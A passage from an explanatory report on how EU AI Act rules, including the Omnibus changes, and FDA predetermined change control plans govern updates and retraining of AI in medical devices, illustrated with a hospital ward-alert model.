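Technical standards could settle some of these questions, but they are late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the oversight and accuracy rules for medical devices and some other products where existing product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify when these limits apply, so a hospital supplier can't yet know exactly which duties it will have.

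The Omnibus may also discourage updates. A type of system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A supplier with an ageing model could therefore save money by not updating it. This incentive would be stronger if routine retraining counts as a significant change.

The European Commission's *Recital 155* calls for providers to monitor systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems, which covers the case of several models used on one ward. The Omnibus permits organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but does not oblige them to look for these biases.

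### What the FDA lets manufacturers plan in advance

American rules address the timing of updates more directly. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device's software may need a new marketing application, which makes frequent retraining slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Some changes still require a new application, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains.

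According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their effects. For the ward alert, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model each January on the last three years of data and release the new version only if it meets stated targets. The manufacturer has to think about updates before there is commercial pressure to release one, but it can then correct an outdated model in weeks.

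The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but the approach is spreading. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. The EU Act makes a similar allowance for systems that continue to learn, if the provider sets out the changes at the first assessment. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI and monitor them after release.

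A January version of the ward alert trained on data from treated patients, like the retrained model that stopped its own alerts in the earlier example, could pass a calibration test on last year's records. The manufacturer could then release it under the plan without another FDA review. A plan can prevent this by requiring a test on patients whose alerts the software withheld, or on wards where it ran silently. It could also require a trial with staff who know the old version, since testing the software alone can't show whether doctors will trust it when they shouldn't.
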